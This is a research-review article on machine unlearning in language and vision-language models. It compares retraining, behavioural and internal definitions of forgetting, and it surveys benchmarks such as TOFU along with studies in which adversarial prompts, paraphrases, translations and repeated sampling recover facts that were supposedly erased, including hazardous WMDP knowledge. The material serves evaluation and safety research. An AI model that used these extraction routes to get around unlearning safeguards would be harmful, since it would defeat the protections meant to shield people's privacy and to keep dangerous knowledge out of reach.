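# Does avoiding a concept count as forgetting it? Behavioural and internal definitions of forgetting in language and multimodal models

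## What it means to make a trained model forget

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make an AI model lose some of what it has learned, such as a person's details, the text of a novel, instructions for making a toxin, or the look of a brand's logo. The term applies whether or not the attempt succeeds. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the computer scientists Cao and Yang, who in 2015 envisioned systems that could remove chosen data, and everything derived from it, completely and quickly.

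Successful forgetting is hard to define. Suppose developers try to make a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text, forget "dog". Before, when asked what a photograph of a spaniel on a lawn showed, the model answered "dog". Now it answers "sheep". Very different states of the network could produce this new answer. The network may process the photograph exactly as before and only avoid the word "dog" at the end. It may have lost the link between the picture and the word, but still answer correctly when asked whether the animal could fetch a stick. It may fail every question about dogs now, but answer them all correctly after further training on ten labelled photographs. Or it may retain nothing about dogs and be in the same state as if no dog had ever appeared in its training data.

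### Where a model holds what it learned

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. It multiplies by numbers called weights, of which a large model has billions, and training adjusts them a little at a time so that the outputs fit the training data better. The weights stay fixed after training. Each new input then produces a vector of activations at every layer, which is that layer's internal representation of the input. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, describe a vision-language model (VLM) as a vision encoder that turns the picture into such vectors, a text encoder that does the same for the words, and a fusion component that combines the two. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next word and builds its answer from those probabilities.

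A trained model has no separate record for "dog". The weights that matter for a spaniel also matter for wolves, fur and lawns. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an engineer can find an entry and delete it. Items can be deleted from the training data this way, but not from the model, because training has spread each item across weights that nobody can read off one by one. Sarwar and colleagues add that removing one association can disturb unrelated behaviour. Images make this worse, since a single photograph may show a dog, a lawn and perhaps a child with a ball, and a method that works on whole images affects all of them. *ICED* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) responds by breaking each image's representation into a weighted mix of named concepts and reducing only the unwanted one.

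People have had several reasons to try anyway. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets individuals demand the erasure of their personal data, though how far that right reaches into a trained model is still in dispute. Deleting a whole model because one person objects would be extreme, and training a new one for each request would cost too much, so researchers looked for a cheaper way to remove one person's data. Later, copyright holders wanted books, songs and characters removed, and safety researchers wanted to remove knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

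### Forget set and retain set

The training data $D$ is divided into a forget set $F$, the items the model should lose, and a retain set $R = D \setminus F$, the items it should keep. Experimenters usually question the model about both. Forget accuracy is the share of forget-set questions it answers correctly, and retain accuracy is the share of retain-set questions it answers correctly. If every question offers four choices, blind guessing scores 25%, the chance level. A model that has lost "dog" and kept everything else should therefore score about 25% on questions about dogs, and its other scores should stay the same.

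The forget set $F$ is hard to specify. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, consider someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song. That person can't say which documents, quotations and near-copies, in a corpus of a trillion words or word-pieces, support the behaviour. On their benchmark CleanSlate, which covers songs and books, searching the corpus for matching words or exact strings often produced forget sets that led to only weak suppression. A forget set for a concept is even harder to specify. For "dog", it would have to include a kitchen photograph with a terrier in it whose caption mentions only the stove, and arguably many novels.

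### Changing the weights, or leaving them alone

Gradient ascent is the plainest method that changes the weights. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct answer, and gradient ascent runs the same process backwards on the forget set. In the notation of Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic review of the field, developers minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

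where $x$ is the input (photograph and question), $y$ the answer to lose ("dog"), and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability of that answer under weights $\theta$. The logarithm of a probability has no floor, so the loss contains no natural stopping point, and a long run wrecks abilities that have nothing to do with dogs. Developers therefore often add a second term that rewards good performance on the retain set.

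Negative preference optimisation (NPO) tames the push itself. It compares the current probability of the unwanted answer with its probability under the original model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a positive constant. If $r$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, differentiating the loss gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r = 1$ and the factor is 1, so both methods begin with the same update. As "dog" becomes less likely, $r$ shrinks and the factor goes to zero, so the updates fade on their own. Both methods are still common baselines. For example, *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (September 2026), a study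 of six open-weight VLMs, uses gradient ascent, two variants with retain terms, and NPO as its general baselines.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that forget-set inputs produce activations close to a random vector at a chosen middle layer, which leaves the later layers little usable information. Other methods train the model on changed labels. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a preparatory stage in which the model captions a photograph of a dog, the developers replace "dog" with another word such as "rabbit", and the model is trained on the altered caption. This weakens the association between the vision encoder's features and the original word.

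Changing a model's weights can badly damage its general abilities. In *Can VLMs Truly Forget?*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a drop from 54.1% to 22.3% on MMMU, a broad exam with questions about images, after gradient ascent and NPO on a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter VLM. They attribute most of the drop to the narrow fine-tuning that experimenters apply before unlearning, which makes it hard to tell how much damage the unlearning itself did.

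The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and control the model's inputs or outputs. A developer can put an instruction before every question ("do not identify dogs"), or a few worked examples in which dog pictures get other answers. A soft prompt uses a short sequence of trained vectors instead of readable words. Filters check the question or the answer. These methods take little compute and are easy to reverse, and instructions and filters suit people who can reach a model only through a company's interface. But none of these methods removes what the model learned. Bogen and colleagues also point out that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to be able to recognise Spiderman, so even if the model had lost the character, the system around it would still hold information about him.

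### Three definitions of success

Under the retraining definition, unlearning succeeds if nobody could tell the result from the retrained reference, a model trained in the same way on $R$ alone. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the data), so the comparison is between distributions of possible models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, write it as

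$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau,$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ the retrained reference, $\mathcal{L}(\cdot)$ the distribution of each, and $\tau$ the difference one is willing to tolerate. The distance may compare weights, or it may compare behaviour over a set of prompts. A popular version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one person's data can affect a result. For every set $S$ of possible outcomes it requires

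$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same again with the two models exchanged. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$ the distributions coincide.

Under what Tan and colleagues call the behaviourist definition, forgetting succeeds only if no probe variant makes the model reveal the target information. A probe is a question or task that tests whether the model still has that information, and probe variants are different forms of question about the same target: direct, negated, multiple-choice, translated and relational. This definition requires no second model. In practice, researchers test only the variants on a chosen list, and Tan and colleagues' list has three levels.

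Under the internal definition, the information must be absent from the weights or internal representations, or at least impossible to restore from them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, the model stops producing the content under ordinary prompts. At the middle level, the knowledge is weaker inside the network but not gone. The highest is "true forgetting", which the survey defines as equivalence to a model trained from scratch without the forget set. This is the retraining definition, and the internal definition needs a reference point of this kind because both of its criteria are relative. Whether information counts as absent depends on how one looks for it. Triantafillou and colleagues note that methods for erasing a concept from representations may guarantee the result only against one class of read-out, such as linear classifiers. Whether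 information counts as impossible to restore depends on how much effort is allowed, since almost any capable VLM could learn "dog" afresh from enough photographs. Yoon and colleagues would compare the recovery with that of a retrained reference, which seems the only sensible way to interpret such a test.

The dog model can meet one definition of forgetting and fail two others. Suppose its weights are frozen, an instruction forbids "dog", and we generously assume that the model obeys under every probe anyone can devise. It meets the behaviourist definition, but it fails the internal one because the network still encodes the spaniel as it always did. It also fails the retraining definition if the forget set is all dog data, because a model trained without that data would sometimes choose "dog" by luck in a four-choice question, and the obedient model never does. This is suppression, in which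 the target no longer appears in outputs although the information remains. Erasure would remove the information itself. More exactly, this suppression is compliance, because it results from an instruction.

Suppose instead that a family withdraws its fifty photographs of the spaniel and the developers retrain from scratch without them. This satisfies the retraining definition exactly, but the new model still labels the spaniel "dog" because thousands of other dogs remain in the data. Triantafillou and colleagues explain such cases through a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model gets an item right when the item was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. If the score is close to zero for everything in the forget set, the correct response to the request is to leave the model as it is. They use "untraining" for removal that aims to match a model retrained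 without the forget set. Removing the concept "dog" would require matching a model trained without any example of a dog, and the fifty photographs are only a sample of those examples.

A model may also pass an internal test of forgetting but fail a behavioural one. For example, a model with no trace of "dog" in its representations could still pick "dog" by elimination if the photograph shows a lead and a water bowl and the other three options are "car", "piano" and "teapot". Bogen and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a user supplies public facts about a person whose records were never in the training data, and the model infers that person's health from patterns it learned from similar people.

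### What deserves the name

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the retraining definition, with a precisely specified forget set. They say most work now called unlearning has other goals, and they write out an objective for each kind of work to show this.

| Kind of method | What developers minimise or do | In the dog model |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood suppression | $\mathbb{E}_F\big[\sum_t \log p_\Theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$ | "Dog" becomes improbable, though the retrained reference might still give it some probability |
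| Obfuscation | $\mathbb{E}_F\big[\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\Theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Vert\, \mathcal{U}\big)\big]$ | All words become about equally likely, where the retrained reference might answer "wolf" with confidence |
| Editing | $\mathbb{E}\big[-\sum_t \log p_\Theta(\bar y_t \mid x, \bar y_{<t})\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Dist}(f_\Theta(x), f_{\Theta_0}(x))\big]$ | "Rabbit" replaces "dog", for no reason that retraining would supply |
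| Refusal | $\mathbb{E}\big[-\sum_t \log p_\Theta(\tilde y_t \mid x, \tilde y_{<t})\big]$ | "I don't know", where the retrained reference would probably guess |
| Control at deployment | A router flags prompts about dogs and a transformation alters their input vectors | Without the router, "dog" comes back |

In these formulas, $p_\Theta$ is the model's probability for the next word, $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, $\bar y$ is a replacement answer, and $\tilde y$ is a stock refusal. The second term of the editing objective keeps the model close to the original, $\Theta_0$, on inputs outside the edit. None of the formulas includes the retrained reference.

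Part of their complaint is about scoring. Many evaluations count a model as having forgotten if its answers no longer resemble the reference answers, so a model that refuses every question scores very well. A model retrained without the data often scores worse, because it may still give partly correct answers based on other data. Less resemblance to the reference answers can therefore mean a bigger departure from the retrained model. The other part concerns what they call derived capabilities. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's mathematical reasoning traces without permission, the model gets better at mathematics, and the firm demands removal. Blocking the problems in those traces leaves the improvement intact on every new problem. If the retrained model lacks the skill, the unlearned model must lose it as well.

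They accept part of each obvious objection. Some people argue that users are safe as long as the model doesn't answer. They concede that non-disclosure is often all an application needs, and ask only that people call it non-disclosure. They agree that retraining a frontier model is often out of reach, but say an author can state a proxy. They also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term, provided it comes with qualifiers that settle what counts as evidence.

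The wide usage is still common. Ren and colleagues divide unlearning into "removal-intended" and "suppression-intended" methods, and count even prompts and output filters as unlearning. *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (2026) trains a VLM to refuse questions about chosen categories and calls this continual unlearning. Bogen and colleagues report the broader usage with little enthusiasm, remarking that output suppression looks more like alignment, the shaping of a model's behaviour to fit what its developers want. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish data deletion, behavioural suppression, knowledge editing and "parametric unlearning", and warn that a change in the weights does not by itself prove that a model has forgotten something.

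Even researchers who want a stricter vocabulary disagree about what it should be. Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent as removal-intended, based on what its users hope to achieve, while Yoon and colleagues classify it as suppression, based on what its loss function rewards. Triantafillou and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for the removal of whole concepts and rename the deletion of specified data, but Yoon and colleagues would use "unlearning" only for that deletion. The argument about evidence looks stronger than the argument about terminology, because a claim to have removed training influence needs a reference model or a decent proxy, whatever the method is called.

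For "dog", though, the retraining definition is less exact than its formula, because someone has to decide which data count as dog data. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to show how arbitrary that decision can be. Removing only the copyrighted images leaves people in Halloween costumes, while removing everything related also takes out comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. Yoon and colleagues would call the suppression of a visual concept only suppression unless someone ties it to a retraining reference, and a concept as common as "dog" has no uncontroversial forget set to leave out of the retraining.

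## Asking in many ways: the behaviourist test

The behaviourist definition spares developers the decision about which training data count as dog data. They need a set of questions, a way to score the answers, and an estimate of how an ignorant model would score. Let $c$ be the target, $P$ a set of probes aimed at it, and $L_M(p,c)$ the leakage of model $M$ on probe $p$, meaning the probability that its answer contains the target information. The model has forgotten $c$ with respect to $P$ if

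$$L_M(p,c) \le b(p) \quad \text{for every } p \in P.$$

The baseline $b(p)$ is the leakage expected from a model that never learned the target. For a four-choice question, it is the chance level of 25%. An open question has no fixed chance level, so the best estimate is the retrained reference's score on the same probe. That score can be above zero because a model that was never trained on anything about an author will still sometimes guess correctly that she writes historical novels.

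The word "every" means the condition must hold even for the worst probe, whose result an average can hide. Suppose a model always reveals a fact under one of 25 possible wordings and never under the other 24. Average leakage is 4%, but anyone who finds that one wording gets the fact every time. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that failure on one wording is weak evidence of forgetting, and it tests each fact in four wordings and ten languages. But its accessibility score averages the four wordings, so a fact that leaks fully under only one of them scores 0.25.

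An average across languages can also hide incomplete removal in some of them. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested unlearned models in 174 combinations of language and script. For gradient difference, which is gradient ascent with a retain term, average removal across languages was 110.5%, where 100% would match a model that never learned the facts. Over-suppression in some languages pushed the average above 100%, even though in the worst language the model kept 26.2% of the access it had gained from fine-tuning.

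No finite set of probes can establish forgetting in general, because there is always another way to ask about a fact. A single reproducible leak can refute the claim, provided it exceeds the baseline by more than chance would explain and the answer was scored correctly. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) call each way of reaching the same information an access path. They accept that testing cannot certify that information is out of reach, and ask benchmarks to report which paths they tested. They would start with the original questions, then try rewordings and translations, and finish with deliberate attempts at extraction.

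Clean results are also weaker than they look. If 40 independent probes produce no leak, the true leak rate $q$ could still be as high as the value at which such a clean run has a 5% chance:

$$(1-q)^{40} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; q = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 0.072.$$

So a model that leaks on 7% of such questions could still get a perfect score. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 probes with no leaks. The bound also assumes that the questions are independent, which is rarely true of real test sets, since a model that leaks on one of twenty questions about an author tends to leak on the others. It applies only to the kind of question in the sample, so a test of forty English questions doesn't show whether the model leaks in Hindi.

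Repeating a question matters as much as varying it, because most chat systems draw each word at random from the model's probabilities and can give a different answer each time. If 2% of the sampled answers to a question leak, the chance of at least one leak in 100 samples is $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$. A test that records only one answer has a 98% chance of missing the leak.

### TOFU and its Forget Quality score

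Many text experiments on unlearning use *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). Its dataset consists of GPT-4-written profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each, 4,000 in all. Because no real text mentions these people, a model can learn about them only from this dataset. Experimenters fine-tune a language model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%). As the retrained reference, they fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model on the remaining authors only. This reference is practical to train because they repeat only the short fine-tuning stage.

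Even here, a model that hasn't been trained on the material scores above zero. Maini and colleagues scored answers with ROUGE-L, which counts the words that an answer shares, in order, with the expected one. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before it was trained on any of the authors in the dataset and 0.98 afterwards. The 0.36 presumably comes from names and phrases that the expected answers repeat from the questions.

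For the forget set the benchmark relies on probabilities instead. Let $\tilde a$ be a reworded correct answer to question $q$, and $\mathcal{A}$ a set of five wrong answers built on a similar sentence. For a question about one author's genre, $\tilde a$ gives historical fiction and a wrong answer gives romance. The Truth Ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

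where the exponents correct for length. Rewording the correct answer matters, because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence the model trained on. A model that knows the fact gives a ratio well below 1. An ignorant model finds the right answer and the wrong ones about equally plausible.

Each forget-set question yields one ratio from the unlearned model and one from the retain-only model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two collections. It takes the widest gap between their cumulative distributions,

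$$D = \sup_x \big|F_{\text{unlearned}}(x) - F_{\text{retain-only}}(x)\big|,$$

and turns it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that wide if both collections came from the same distribution. This p-value is the Forget Quality score. A high value means that the test found no clear difference between the unlearned model and one that never met the forgotten authors.

Forget Quality is more principled than a count of wrong answers because it has a built-in baseline. But failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none, and the power of the test depends on the number of questions. With two authors and 40 questions, the widest gap can reach 30 percentage points before the p-value falls below 0.05. With 400 questions, a gap of 10 points is enough. The test also compares the two collections without matching them question by question, so a model that kept one fact and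 over-suppressed another could still pass. A low score also doesn't show whether the model favours true answers more or less than an ignorant model would, since either difference can make it fail.

Maini and colleagues also warned that unlearning might change a model's outputs only around a particular phrasing, giving a false promise of forgetting. This problem hardly arose in their own experiments, because none of their four baseline methods scored well without ruining the model. Newer methods regularly score above 0.9, so how a model responds when someone changes the question now matters a great deal.

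### Changing the question

The smallest change to a question is in its wording. Skow and colleagues rewrote TOFU questions using 25 types of paraphrase, each defined by a single linguistic change. After unlearning, rewordings with modal verbs left the correct answer most accessible in all three model families they tested. In one example, the model still assigned the correct answer a probability of 0.827 when asked in English for the name of an author born in Baku on a certain date, and 0.621 when the parts of the request were reordered. Both would count as failures to forget, but a method that lowered probabilities to near a pass threshold could pass on one wording and fail on the other.

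An open question requires the model to produce a name, while a multiple-choice question only requires it to recognise one, so the model might still recognise a weakened fact that it can't produce. The chance of guessing correctly also rises from close to zero for an unusual name in an open question to 25% with four options, so differences in raw scores between the formats partly reflect luck rather than knowledge.

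Completion probes give the model the beginning of a text and let it continue. This can matter because unlearning may mainly suppress the start of an answer. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tracked next-word probabilities in an unlearned model and found that it rarely began the forgotten answer, but continued it with high confidence once the first revealing token was in place.

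Multi-step probes are questions whose answers depend on the forgotten fact. If a model should have lost an author's birthplace, a tester can ask which currency the author would have used as a child. A correct answer suggests that the model still uses the birthplace internally, even if it never names it. Text benchmarks include few such questions, and image models allow richer ones about relations between things in a picture.

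### High scores and high recovery rates

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, shows the sharpest contrast so far between a good Forget Quality score and bad behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU and applied six unlearning methods to the same checkpoint. They then tested four of the methods with adversarial prompts, which a second language model wrote and revised to draw out the forgotten answer. The test used eight families of prompts on the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions about two authors, so each method produced 320 responses.

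| Method | Forget Quality (40 questions) | Adversarial recovery |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO, a simplified NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also rewards plausible substitute answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

Three methods had a Forget Quality above 0.91 but recovery rates of about three quarters. RMU, which had the lowest Forget Quality of the four, had the highest recovery rate, at 84.3%. Recovery ranged from 45% to 95% across prompt families and was lowest for multiple-choice prompts. Microsoft Research's blog post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026) describes the result as a gap between looking forgotten and resisting recovery.

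These percentages depend on what counted as a recovery. Gupta and colleagues counted a response if a judge model, fine-tuned for TOFU, gave it a leakage score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. One annotator then checked ten responses without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the disagreements, the judge had scored plausible but false answers as leaks. In the third, a correct disclosure scored just under the threshold. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that ten hand-picked responses cannot establish the judge's error rate.

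They also point to a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and ROUGE-L, but this is weaker support for the judge than it seems. TOFU's answers are full sentences in which only a few words contain the fact, and Reisizadeh and colleagues found that false answers score highly on word overlap for this reason. A judge that gave high scores for familiar sentence structure would correlate well with ROUGE-L and make the same mistakes.

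A larger gap is that Gupta and colleagues use a retain-only model to compute Forget Quality but don't report its recovery rate under the adversarial prompts. Without that baseline, $b(p)$, we can't tell how much of the 72.8% a model that never learned the facts would have achieved. It might be a fair amount, since some answers are easy to guess. One of the forty questions asks for the birthplace of an author surnamed Al-Kuwaiti, and the expected answer is Kuwait City. The procedure also revised and retried unsuccessful prompts, which gives a guessing model several chances. If the retain-only model had scored 70%, only 17.5 points of the original 87.5% would reflect learned facts, and NPO would have removed 14.7 of them, or 84%. If it had scored 10%, the same 14.7 points would be only 19% of the 77.5 points that reflect learned facts.

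Some of the recovery is surely real, because several audited responses reproduce long reference sentences almost word for word, which a model that had never seen them could hardly do. If most leaks came from guessable questions, the same questions should leak under every method, but leakage scores for matched prompts correlated only weakly between methods, from −0.02 to 0.29. This also hints that some of the recovery is real, although noise in the prompts and in the judge would weaken the correlations too. The study provides strong evidence that a high Forget Quality does not imply resistance to determined questioning, but much weaker evidence of how much knowledge survives.

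Its comparison between families of methods has a different problem. Gupta and colleagues left the two prompt-based methods out of the adversarial test because their Forget Quality falls towards zero as the forget set grows. But Forget Quality is a p-value, so the same gap from the reference gives a lower score when there are more questions. In-context unlearning, which puts worked examples in front of the question, scored 0.405 with 40 questions, 0.088 with 200 and 0.006 with 400. Under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov formula, those scores correspond to widest gaps of about 20, 12.5 and 12 percentage points, so the method moved closer to the reference as its score fell. NPO's score of 0.919 on 40 questions corresponds to the same 12.5-point gap as in-context unlearning's 0.088 on 200. The prompt-based methods may well be weak, but these scores don't show that they get worse with larger forget sets,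 and the adversarial test would have been informative for them too.

### Silence in another language

Gupta and colleagues also translated the forty questions into seven languages and asked them without adversarial wording. Only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) leaked. German had the highest rate, at 10%, while Hindi, Arabic and Japanese had no leaks.

Using cTOFU, a translated version of the benchmark, Lizzo and Heck found that forgetting in one language does not always transfer to others. They made Llama 3 forget 20 authors in English with UNLEARN, their own method, which finds the directions in the weights tied to a set of facts and removes them. The model then passed the Forget Quality test (they require a p-value above 0.1) in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its native script. When they made the model forget in Hindi instead,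 the forgetting transferred even less reliably to the other languages.

These results can both be correct. Gupta and colleagues counted a leak when a response had a ROUGE-L above 0.3, a threshold they had not checked against human judgement. If they kept the reference answers in English, a perfect answer in Hindi script would have scored close to zero. Lizzo and Heck compared probabilities, which can show that a model assigns a higher probability to the true answer even if it never generates it. They also used 400 questions instead of 40, so their test could detect much smaller differences. But their failing score shows only that the model differs from the reference in native-script Hindi, not that a user who asked in Hindi would get the answer.

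A more basic reason to distrust a low leak rate in another language is that the model may never have been able to answer in that language. Skow and colleagues fine-tuned three model families on the facts in one language at a time and tested in which other languages the models gained access to them. When both question and answer had to be in the other language, Aya and Qwen models gained access in about 65% of cases, and Llama models in only 29.6%. In the remaining 70% of cases, a Llama model's failure to answer after unlearning would be no evidence of forgetting, because it could not answer before unlearning either. Gupta and colleagues used a Llama model and do not report its leak rates in the seven languages before unlearning, so their zeros for Hindi, Arabic and Japanese are hard to interpret.

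Weakness in a language can also produce the opposite error. Lizzo and Heck's earlier study of cTOFU, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), tested Llama 2 and Mistral, two models with little ability in Spanish. Forget Quality was poor with every method and in both directions between English and Spanish, while general ability stayed high. Lizzo and Heck attribute this to overfitting on text in a language the models had little ability in, and conclude that analysis of such models is flawed.

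A fair test in any language therefore needs scores from three models. Skow and colleagues combine them in a measure of residual access,

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{U}} - p_{\text{O}}}{p_{\text{FT}} - p_{\text{O}}},$$

where $p_{\text{U}}$, $p_{\text{O}}$ and $p_{\text{FT}}$ are the probabilities of the correct answer in the unlearned, retain-only and originally fine-tuned models. At $R = 0$ the unlearned model matches the one that never learned the fact, and at $R = 1$ unlearning has achieved nothing. If the denominator is close to zero, the language offers nothing to forget and should drop out of the test.

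It also helps to vary the language of the question and the language of the answer separately. In Llama models, fine-tuning in one language raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.45 when only the question was in another language, but by 0.03 when both the question and the answer were. So if a model learned a fact in English, a tester who asks about it in Hindi has a far better chance of finding what remains by accepting an answer in English than by requiring one in Hindi.

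With these controls, some cross-language leaks are clearly real. In one example, Skow and colleagues unlearned a fact using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for the question in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in native script. The model could therefore answer the native-script question both before and after unlearning. RMU left the largest gaps, achieving at least 90% removal in only 18% of the other languages.

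Forgetting can also spread too far. Shao and colleagues tested six methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using some requests to forget in every language and others to forget in only one. Forgetting remained incomplete across languages under the universal requests, and the effects of the single-language requests spread to other languages. Shao and colleagues present the single-language setting as a stress test of control. They do not claim that it removes the knowledge, and such a claim would be hard to reconcile with keeping the fact available in nine other languages.

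### Asking the same question again

Testers can also sample repeatedly from the same prompt, without rewording it. Benchmarks usually use greedy decoding, which takes the model's single most probable continuation, whereas deployed systems usually sample. In earlier work on training data extraction, *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) compared six decoding schemes and found that almost every random scheme overtook greedy decoding after roughly 3 to 20 samples per passage.

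Reisizadeh and colleagues turned this into a measure for unlearning. If $S_1, \dots, S_k$ are the leakage scores of $k$ sampled answers to one question, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big],$$

the expected score of the most revealing answer. When each answer simply leaks or doesn't, this is the chance of at least one leak. To estimate it, they draw $n = 200$ answers, count the $c$ that leak, and compute how often a random choice of $k$ among them would include at least one:

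$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

For example, four leaks in 200 answers give a leak@10 of about 19%. Using all 200 answers makes the estimate steadier than drawing $k$ of them and taking the worst.

On TOFU, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, they used a second model to decide whether each answer implied the expected one. These are some of the results when the model sampled freely from its whole vocabulary:

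| Model | One sample | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, an NPO variant | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.602 |
| RULE, their own method | 0.001 | 0.041 |

With 128 samples, NPO produces three quarters of the answers, but the retrained reference, which never saw the forget set, produces 62% of them by chance, because genres, genders and parents' professions are easy to hit in 128 guesses. NPO's excess over the reference is 0.037 with one sample and 0.123 with 128. NPO therefore does leak, and the leak grows with repeated sampling, but it is a fraction of the raw figure, which on its own would suggest that NPO forgets almost nothing. The adversarial test by Gupta and colleagues could have benefited from a control of this kind.

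The rankings also depend on the number of samples, since LoUK looks better than BLUR-NPO after one sample and worse after 128. Leak rates also differ widely between questions. If every question leaked at NPO's average rate of 20.6%, practically all of them would have leaked within 128 tries. Since a quarter did not, the leaks must be concentrated in some questions, and a calculation like the one for a 2% leak rate holds only for one question at a time.

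Leakage also depends on sampling settings. Temperature flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities, and top-p restricts each choice to the most likely words that together reach a given share of the probability. On TOFU, raising the temperature did little while top-p stayed at 0.2, because that setting often leaves only one or two words to choose from. Raising top-p to 1 exposed leaks even at a low temperature. A developer can therefore reduce leakage by narrowing the sampling, without changing the information stored in the model.

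RULE shows a consequence of the one-sided criterion. It samples answers from the model during unlearning, adds the ones that leak to the forget set, and trains against them too. The resulting model stays far below the baseline even after 128 samples, so it easily passes the behaviourist test on these probes. Yet an ignorant model would give the right answer to most of these questions by chance in that many attempts, and this one almost never does. Reisizadeh and colleagues fairly describe this as near-zero leakage, but a model would also behave this way if training had taught it which answers to avoid. Under the retraining definition, falling below the reference is a failure, just as exceeding it would be.

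### Similar answers, different changes in the weights

A tester who sees only answers cannot tell which weights an unlearning method altered. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, propose a check that experimenters can run beside the behavioural ones. They take a collection of texts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and measure how sensitive the model's prediction loss $\ell$ is to each weight $w_i$, as an average of squared slopes:

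$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\frac{\partial \ell(x_j)}{\partial w_i}\Big)^2.$$

They then compute the percentage change in the whole pattern of sensitivities between the original and the unlearned model, separately for text about the target, text on neighbouring subjects that the model should keep, and general text.

If all three collections shift by less than 1.5%, they call the method a no-op. If general text shifts at least three quarters as much as the target or its neighbours, whichever shifts more, they call it globally destructive. They call the remaining methods partially localised if the target shifts more than its neighbours, and collateral dominant otherwise.

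Of 12 methods tested on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous biological and cyber knowledge, three had no effect and four damaged the model globally. Only RMU counted as partially localised, and narrowly, with its sensitivity pattern shifting by 7.05% on the target and 6.04% on neighbouring subjects. The other four, including NPO, changed the neighbours more than the target. After NPO, accuracy fell by 29.4% on the target questions and 16.4% on neighbouring ones, which looks like reasonably selective forgetting, but the sensitivity pattern shifted by 6.06% on the target and 12.24% on the neighbours.

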